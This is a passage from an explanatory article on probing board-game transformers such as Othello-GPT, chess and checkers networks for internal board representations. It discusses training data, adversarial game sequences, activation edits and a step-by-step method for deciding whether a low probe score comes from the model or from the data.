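The three random sets give the clearest evidence about quantity, because all three contain the same kind of game. Going from 500,000 games to 10 million cut the probe's errors by more than two-thirds. However, every network went through its training set three times, so those with more games also trained for longer. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the new games.

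With 500,000 games each, the random-game and high-quality networks made legal moves equally often, so training on strong play did not by itself cause illegal moves. The probe was about six points more accurate on the high-quality network, the opposite of the Othello result. But the test games probably differed in difficulty, so this does not show that a network learns the board better from high-quality games. The random games were 29% longer on average, and random moves leave the pieces in positions that are harder to guess.

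Balogh and Jelasity probed only the final layer and used colour labels on both players' turns. Both choices could lower their scores, so the scores are more useful for comparing their networks with one another than with Karvonen's.

### Predicting every legal move

Balogh and Jelasity also trained networks that help test whether strong play makes part of the board irrelevant. These networks trained on the same games but learned to predict all the legal moves instead of the one played. The training target gave equal probability to every piece that could move, and then to every square the chosen piece could reach. Good moves counted no more than bad ones, so a network could not ignore part of the board just because strong players would not move there.

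This change made little difference to the probe's accuracy, which fell from 90.1% to 88.5% on the high-quality games and from 96.4% to 95.8% on the engine games, and rose from 97.0% to 97.3% on the Lichess games. If strong play had been hiding part of the board, accuracy should have risen on the human and engine games. Irrelevance therefore does not seem to be the main problem, at least in chess and at the final layer.

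Another variation trained the network and a board probe together, adjusting the network to make the board easier for the probe to read. On new games, probe accuracy rose from 84.2% to 98.3% with 500,000 random games and from 90.1% to 98.8% with the high-quality ones. The network was therefore large enough to hold the board, and 500,000 games were enough to learn it when the training also supplied the true positions. Training on moves alone had not made the board as readable at the final layer.

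The better board representation did not raise the share of legal moves, which stayed at about 96% for both sets of 500,000 games. The illegal-move rate is therefore a poor substitute for a probe when comparing training sets.

### Games chosen to cause mistakes

A network trained on human games may track the board only in the kinds of positions that people reach. Ordinary test games would not reveal this, so Balogh and Jelasity used adversarial sequences, which are legal games steered towards a mistake by the network. An adversary played White against the network in 1,000 games, each starting from ten moves taken from the network's training games. The strongest adversary chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The adversary won if the network made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over.

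Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 97.2% of the time. Illegal moves made up 44.5 percentage points of this, and wrong predictions about the end of the game made up the rest. Against the Lichess network, it succeeded in just under 40% of games.

The Lichess network did much worse when the games began with random moves. The adversary's success rate rose to 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network had seemed reliable because it plays good moves, which keep the game close to the positions it trained on. This is evidence that variety in the training games matters. But the random-game network was even easier to defeat from familiar openings, so training on random games does not guarantee a more reliable network.

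These mistakes do not necessarily come from a wrong board. Balogh and Jelasity also tested an adversary that chose moves to make the board probe less accurate. In about 81% of the cases where it forced an illegal move from the Lichess network, the move was also illegal on the board that the probe read. The figure was 86% for the network trained on 10 million random games, but only 61% for the one trained on 500,000. A wrong board can therefore explain more of the illegal moves when the training set is small.

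### The awkward case of checkers

In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained one network on 22,607 human games of checkers and another on 16 million random games. The random-game network made far fewer legal moves despite training on about 700 times as many games. The two networks had similar probe scores.

The networks read and write games one character at a time. Joshi and colleagues had each network write 100 games and counted the legal moves before the first error. The 8-layer network trained on human games made no errors by the end of training and produced 4,808 legal moves, or about 48 per game. The network trained on random games produced about 100 in total.

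Linear probes then classified each of the 32 squares used in checkers as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table gives their accuracy in per cent for networks with eight layers:

| Layer | Human games | Random games | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| 2 | 80.2 | 74.1 | 75.1 |
| 3 | 80.6 | 74.9 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 75.5 |
| 5 | 82.3 | 87.0 | 75.6 |
| 6 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 75.6 |
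| 7 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 75.6 |
| 8 | 84.8 | 83.5 | 75.7 |

Both networks may track the board about equally well, and something else may have made the random-game network's moves worse. Joshi and colleagues point out that their legal-move test is strict, because a single wrong character ends the game. The notation makes such errors more likely because captures vary in length, with one jump or several.

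The network trained on random games averaged about one legal move per game, which is too few for occasional errors to explain. Checkers has only seven possible first moves, and a network trained on millions of games should produce several legal moves before errors in tracking the board lead to an illegal one. A fault in the training or in how the network generated games seems more likely. Joshi and colleagues found training on random games less stable, and they list the failure to get valid games from that network as a limitation.

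The other reading is that neither probe score is high enough to show that the network tracks the board. Even at the best layer, the probes get about four of the 32 squares wrong per board. They score only 11 or 12 points higher than probes on the untrained network, and a network might gain that much by following the latest moves while missing captures. The labels also do not distinguish kings from ordinary pieces. Only kings can move backwards, so even a perfect score would not show that the network has all the information it needs to find legal moves.

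If its board was so incomplete, the human-game network may have played without errors by memorising its training games. A network that copies a familiar game can produce legal moves without knowing where the pieces are. Joshi and colleagues trained with batches of 100 texts for 600,000 steps, which is 60 million texts, or nearly 2,700 for each human training game. Karvonen checked for memorisation in chess and found that all 100 games in a sample had departed from every training game by the tenth turn.

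The second reading fits the results better because it explains both networks' probe scores and may also explain the human-game network's perfect play. A test on unseen games could help settle the matter. At each turn, the researcher would give the network the true moves so far and check only its next move, so an early error would not end the test. The untrained baseline also needs separate scores for random and human games, because one kind may be easier to guess than the other. Joshi and colleagues give only one score per layer for the untrained 8-layer network.

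CheckersGPT therefore doesn't show that the kind or number of games is unimportant. The two training sets differ in both, and the random-game network may not have trained properly.

### Equal training sets, each tested on both kinds of game

To separate the causes, a researcher would train one network on human games and another on the same number of random games, then probe both networks on both kinds of game. For Othello, this would mean drawing about 112,000 games from the 20 million random ones. The networks should have the same design and train for the same number of steps. In chess, the total number of moves should match too, because random games tend to be longer.

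The random games also need checking for variety. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) notes that random sequences of actions often return to earlier states and so never get far from the start. The paper also tries random sequences that exclude any action leading back to a visited state. Othello does not have this problem because every move adds a disc, but in chess a knight can move back and forth. Counting the distinct positions in each training set would show how varied it is.

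If a probe trained only on human games does badly on random ones, the fault may lie in the probe rather than the network. The researcher can avoid this by training each probe on an equal mix of both kinds of game, then scoring the two kinds separately. Neither network should have trained on any of these games, and an untrained network should provide a baseline score for each kind.

The likely explanation for a gap like the one in Othello then depends on the pattern of scores:

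| Result with equal training sets | Likely explanation for the original gap |
|---|---|
| Both networks do about equally well on both kinds of game | Too few human games |
| The random-game network does better on both | Too little variety, or strong play that makes part of the board irrelevant |
| Each network does better on its own kind of game | Each network tracks the board best in familiar positions |

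If the random-game network does better on both, the researcher can train a third network on the human games with every legal move as the target. If its probe score improves, that would point to irrelevance; otherwise, lack of variety is more likely. Training on random-game sets of several sizes would also show how quickly accuracy rises with the number of games.

Each network in the comparison should be trained several times from different starting weights. Chawla and colleagues trained each of theirs only once because of the computing it required, and a difference of a point or two between single runs could be chance. Small training sets make repeated runs more practical. Balogh and Jelasity's training times ranged from 70 minutes to 37 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the size of the dataset. They have released their networks and games, so a researcher could begin by taking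 the two networks trained on 500,000 games and probing each on the kind of game the other learned from.

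## Deciding whether a shortfall lies in the model or the data

Training new networks is the most resource-intensive way to explain a low probe score, but a researcher can first test many other explanations on the existing network. The least demanding of these tests use only the predictions the probe has already made, and the most demanding change the network's activations.

The table lists eight steps, roughly in order of the work they take. Its second column includes both probe and data faults, because either can keep the probe from recovering a board that the network represents. Several faults can occur together, so the researcher should stop after finding one only if correcting it removes the whole shortfall.

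| Step | Points to the data or the probe | Points to the model | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bound the effect of label errors | Correcting the labels removes the shortfall | No result does so alone | The label error rate is as large as the shortfall, but the labels remain uncorrected |
| 2. Plot errors by square, piece and move number | Errors begin abruptly or affect every case of one rule | Errors rise gradually, and illegal moves rise in the same places | Errors are spread evenly |
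| 3. Add training data for the probe | The score keeps rising | The curve is flat for varied positions, and the score on training positions is just as low | The curve is flat, but all the positions are of one kind |
| 4. Compare probes and layers | Another probe or layer removes the shortfall, with no such gain on an untrained network | Every probe falls short at every layer | A larger probe gains as much on an untrained network |
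| 5. Change the label scheme | The score rises and the floor does not | No result does so alone | No scheme helps, or the floor rises with the score |
| 6. Probe a second set of positions | The score changes, but the share of headroom recovered does not | The share falls, even for a probe trained on both sets | One set has almost no headroom |
| 7. Check the network's moves | They fit the labelled board, or replay shows that the label is wrong | They fit the probe's board, and replay confirms the label | They are legal on both boards or on neither |
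| 8. Intervene on the activations | The moves change as if the edit had affected another square or colour | Writing in the correct piece makes the moves fit the correct board | The edit has no effect or produces nonsense |

### Patterns in the errors

Label errors can change the score by no more than the label error rate, so auditing the labels shows how much of the shortfall must have another cause. The next step is to sort the errors by square, piece and move number.

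A labelling program that gets a rule wrong usually does so every time the rule applies. For example, labels that lag by half a move are wrong on every square that has just changed. A network's errors tend to be more gradual. Li and colleagues found a milder pattern in Othello-GPT when they grouped squares by time since their last change. Nonlinear probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had changed some time ago, and less accurate on those that had changed very recently or very long ago. A somewhat higher error rate on squares that have just changed may therefore come from the network, while near-total disagreement there suggests a timing fault in the labels.

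Errors that increase late in the game can also come from the model rather than the data. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves in 1,000 games. This probability rose with move number and reached 7.1% at move 58. The measurement doesn't use a probe, so it is useful to plot alongside the probe's errors. However, it relies on a program to replay the games, and a fault in that program could affect both plots.

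A plot of probe errors may not show whether the model or the data is at fault, as pawn promotion in chess illustrates. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer network on 94 million human games. It recommended legal moves 99.9% of the time, and most of its illegal moves came immediately after a promotion. They attribute this to the rarity of promotions, which occur in only a third of games. Probe errors on promoted pieces could come from the same weakness in the model, but a labelling program that ignored promotion would produce a similar plot. Printing a few labelled boards after promotions would show whether the program was at fault.

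### Learning curves for the probe

A probe can score badly because it was trained on too few examples. To check, the researcher trains it on 1,000 games, then 2,000, 4,000 and so on, always testing on the same separate games. If the score still rises with each doubling, the probe needs more data, and its latest score is weak evidence about the network. A training score far above the test score is another sign of too little data.

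Probes with more weights usually need more examples. For one Othello square, a linear probe has 1,536 weights (512 × 3), while a nonlinear probe with 128 hidden units has 65,920. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) cites this need for data as a reason to prefer small probes, along with the risk that a large probe learns the task itself.

Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games, but their linear probes converged after about 100,000 training samples. Too little training data could explain much of the nine-point gap between Garg's nonlinear colour probes and those of Li and colleagues. A learning curve would test this.

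If the learning curve is flat, more examples of the same kind won't help, but the examples may still cover too narrow a range of positions. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites studies in which probes stopped improving past some amount of data, but adding new kinds of data kept helping. For instance, a probe trained only on openings may stop improving on openings without learning to decode endgame positions.

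### Other probes, layers and labels

If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the network may store the board in a form that does not match the labels. This happened with colour labels in Othello. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* raises another possibility, that the nonlinear probe itself computed the board. Running the same probe on an untrained network helps to distinguish the two. The nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues did much worse on an untrained network, so its high score depended on something that training had added.

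The choice of layer can also create a shortfall. In the chess network of Davis and colleagues, a linear probe was 78% accurate on the initial encoding of the moves, 90% at layer 3, 95% at layers 6 to 8, and slightly less accurate in the last four layers. A researcher who probed only layer 3 would measure twice as many errors as one who probed layer 7.

Changing the label scheme takes more work, because every probe needs retraining. The mine/yours labels show how much the change can improve probe accuracy. If several schemes fail, the result is harder to interpret, since the network may use categories that no one has tried.

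### A second set of positions

A probe may score lower on one set of positions because that set is harder. If it closes 80% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy on both sets, it will score 96% where the floor is 80% and 92% where the floor is 60%. In Othello, 50 of the 64 squares are empty after ten moves, but only ten are empty after 50 moves. Occupied squares are harder to classify than empty ones, so raw accuracy can fall during a game even if the network represents occupied squares equally well throughout.

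Garg's experiment with networks that estimate an effect by combining several studies shows what happens when the ceiling changes too. The studies' results differ partly because of sampling error and partly because the effect itself varies between studies. The networks received the variance of each study's sampling error, σ², but had to infer the variance between studies, τ², from how widely the results were spread. The best weight for a study is

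$$w = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

and the sum of the weights is the total precision. Garg trained probes to predict the logarithm of this sum, and τ² itself.

Garg then changed the data so that sampling error dominated. Its median share of a study's variance rose from 31% to 71%. These are the results for the largest network:

| Measure | Total precision, original data | Total precision, shifted data | τ², original data | τ², shifted data |
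|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe *R*² | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The τ² probe follows the same pattern as the total precision probe. Both ceilings fell because even a perfect reader can learn less about τ² from noisier studies, so the lower scores reflect a loss of information in the data.

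The network's prediction error rose by a factor of 12 to 15 on the shifted data. Part of this was unavoidable, since noisier studies also make the overall effect harder to estimate. Garg compared the network with an ideal estimator that knows the true τ². The network's error was within 3% of the ideal estimator's on the original data, but 2.1 to 2.6 times as large on the shifted data. These figures imply that the ideal estimator's own error rose roughly five to seven times, and that the network also became worse relative to the ideal estimator.

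The ideal estimator's access to τ² probably doesn't explain the wider gap, because τ² affects the weights less when sampling error dominates. The network seems to have kept a similar share of the available information about the weights but used it less well. A good probe score therefore doesn't rule out a fault in the network, since the fault may lie in later calculations that the probe doesn't measure.

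With correct board labels, the ceiling stays at 100%, so only the floor can change between sets of positions.

Davis and colleagues' best chess probe was 95% accurate and Karvonen's was 99.6% accurate, although both networks recommended legal moves at least 99.8% of the time. Davis and colleagues trained their probe on activations from the last few tokens of each game, whereas Karvonen's code cut off long endings. The networks also took different notations as input. Testing each network on both endings and middlegames, with probes trained on both, would show how much of the accuracy gap comes from the positions.

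### Which board the network's moves fit

The network's predicted moves are evidence that does not depend on the probe reading the activations correctly. Where the probe and label disagree, the researcher builds one board from the labels and another from the probe's answers. A rules engine then lists the legal moves on each. Only moves that are legal on just one of the boards can help decide between them.

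Suppose a probe and a label give different owners for the disc on C6 in an Othello game. The player about to move has a disc on B6, the opponent has one on C7, and D6 and C8 are empty. If C6 belongs to the opponent, D6 is legal because a disc there would enclose C6. If C6 belongs to the player about to move, C8 is legal because a disc there would enclose C7. Suppose also that nothing else makes either move legal. A network that predicts D6 is then treating C6 as the opponent's disc, and one that predicts C8 is treating it as the player's own.

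The researcher must then replay the game with a trusted program, because moves that fit the probe's board can mean two different things:

| Predicted moves fit | Replay confirms | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled board | Labelled board | The probe, its training data or the chosen layer |
| Probe's board | Labelled board | The network has the wrong board |
| Probe's board | Probe's board | The label is wrong |
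| Neither board | Either board | Unclear |

This check works best on networks trained on random play, which should give similar probabilities to all legal moves. If there are eight, each should get about 12.5%, so a probability near zero for D6 is evidence that the network treats it as illegal. A network trained on human games might give D6 a low probability only because it is a bad move, so a high probability for a move that is legal on only one board is much better evidence than a low one.

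In chess, the probe's board may be impossible, with two white kings or none. The researcher can avoid this by starting from the labelled board and changing one disputed square at a time, skipping any change that makes the position impossible.

The kind of illegal move can also reveal a labelling fault. Cao and colleagues divide illegal Othello moves into moves on occupied squares, moves that enclose no discs, and moves that would be legal on the opponent's turn. If the network often seems to predict moves for the wrong player just after a pass, the labels probably have the wrong player to move.

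Predicted moves may fit neither the true board nor the one the probe decodes, as often happened in the adversarial chess games in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, an adversary that chose moves to make the probe less accurate succeeded 54.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for one that chose moves at random. Errors in a final-layer probe were therefore a poor guide to when this network would fail.

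Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a network uses an internal board. The single-layer networks of Hazineh and colleagues did not use their boards to choose moves, yet even the smallest predicted legal Othello moves about 95% of the time. In the full Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. This becomes more common towards the end of the game, when most empty squares are legal moves and simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Disagreements from the first half of the game are therefore more informative.

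Playing strength is an even less reliable test of whether a network represents the board. In Karvonen's *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a probe for playing strength classified White as a weak player in 99.4% of the games that began with random moves. Adding a high-skill direction to the network's activations improved its play in such games, so some of its bad moves came from imitating weak players, which a network can do even if it represents the board perfectly.

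Researchers can also compare different orders of moves that lead to the same board. The labels are then identical, so they cannot be the reason a probe reads the two sequences differently. Davis and colleagues found that activations from such sequences were more alike than those from unrelated positions, and that this gap grew in later layers. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which an Othello network trained on championship games failed a related test. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board.

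### Changing the board inside the network

An intervention tests whether the network uses what the probe reads. In symbols, the simple edit that Nanda and colleagues used is

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

where *x* is the original list of activations, *d* is the probe's direction for the wanted category and *α* is the strength of the change.

Li and colleagues had to repeat their edits at several layers because later layers could restore the original disc. The edits also worked on 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, reducing the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from its representation of the board.

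Nanda and colleagues also erased discs instead of changing their owner, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Their edits worked late in the game too, averaging 0.112 errors, even though the network can sometimes compute legal moves before it has computed the whole board state.

Davis and colleagues tested nearly 500,000 edits to their chess network, removing the piece that it was about to move. The edits raised the share of the network's probability on moves that were legal without that piece from about 41% to 88.8%. Random edits of the same size left its top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect depended on the probe's direction and not just on disturbing the network.

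The layer where a probe reads the board most accurately may not be the best layer to edit. A preprint of this study, *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), includes a layer-by-layer comparison that is not in the journal version. Edits had little effect before layer 2, worked best from layers 3 to 7 and became less effective after that. Probe accuracy peaked at layers 7 and 8. Davis and colleagues suggest that early edits fail because the network has not yet computed the board state, and late edits fail because it has already used it. A failed edit at the layer with the best probe score therefore does not show that the network does not use the board state.

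Partial success is also hard to interpret. After deleting pieces from the chess network's internal board, Karvonen could not tell whether the remaining illegal moves came from a crude edit or a poor representation. Choosing the best edit strength separately for each move raised the share of legal moves from 92% to about 98%, which suggests that the edit caused much of the problem. However, the 98% figure is an upper estimate, because Karvonen chose each strength by checking which one gave legal moves.

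The researcher can edit the network's activations at positions where its predicted moves fit the probe's board but replaying the game confirms the label. If the network's error was in the representation being edited, writing in the correct piece should make the moves fit the correct board. If the moves instead change as if a different square had been edited, the labels may have swapped squares, which need not lower the probe's accuracy.

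### Why a failed search does not show absence

A network may represent the board even if every probe fails. The steps cover only the probes, layers and label schemes that the researcher thinks of. Linear probes, for example, seemed to fail on Othello-GPT until researchers changed the labels.

The meaning of complete absence is also unclear. If the activations preserve the full list of moves, a powerful enough probe could work out the board from them. Anyone claiming that the representation is missing therefore needs to specify the kind of probe, the labels, the layers and the amount of training data. For example, the claim might be that no linear probe trained on 16,000 games with mine/yours labels scored above 80% at any of eight layers.

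A claim that a network doesn't represent the board is stronger if the same code succeeds on a network known to represent it. A linear probe with mine/yours labels should score about 99.5% on the later layers of the published Othello-GPT. If the researcher's code scores only 91% there, the fault is probably in the code, the labels or the positions. If the code reaches the expected score, a failure on another network is better evidence that the two networks differ.

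### An invented case

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on an Othello network that learned from random games. The probe is trained with mine/yours labels on 1,000 championship games and scores 91% at layer 4. An audit finds that 2% of the test labels are wrong. These figures are invented, and we assume the audit is exact. Even if the probe was right wherever the label was wrong, its true accuracy is at most 93%, so at least seven points of the nine-point shortfall must have another cause.

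The researcher sorts the errors and finds boards where every disc's owner is reversed just after a pass. When the researcher corrects the program and rescores the same probe, its accuracy rises to 92.6%. The other errors increase gradually during the game, but this pattern does not identify their cause.

Retraining the probe with correct labels and more games gives an accuracy of 94.1% with 2,000 games, 94.9% with 4,000, and 95.1% with either 8,000 or 16,000, so accuracy now levels off at 8,000 games. Moving the probe from layer 4 to layer 6 raises accuracy to 96.4%, while a nonlinear probe adds only 0.2 points. Colour labels lower the linear probe's accuracy to 76%, so the researcher keeps the mine/yours labels.

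The researcher next trains the linear probe on an equal mix of championship and random games. It scores 97.0% on championship positions and 99.2% on random ones. The estimated floors are 79% and 81%, so the probe recovers 86% of the headroom on championship positions and 96% on random ones. A difference in floors cannot explain this gap, so the network may track the board less well in championship games.

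To check, the researcher finds 500 championship positions where the probe and label disagree and the two boards allow different moves. A separate replay program confirms every label. The network's top move is legal only on the probe's board in 380 positions and only on the labelled board in 70. The other 50 are inconclusive. Editing the activations to represent the correct discs makes the top move legal on the labelled board in 350 of the 380 positions, compared with six for random changes of the same size.

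Correcting the labels has recovered 1.6 points, adding training games 2.5, switching to a better layer 1.3 and using more varied training games 0.6. These gains might have been different if the researcher had made the changes in another order. Three points of the shortfall remain, and the last two tests suggest that most of them come from discs that the network itself gets wrong. The network represents the board, but less accurately in championship games than in the random games it learned from.
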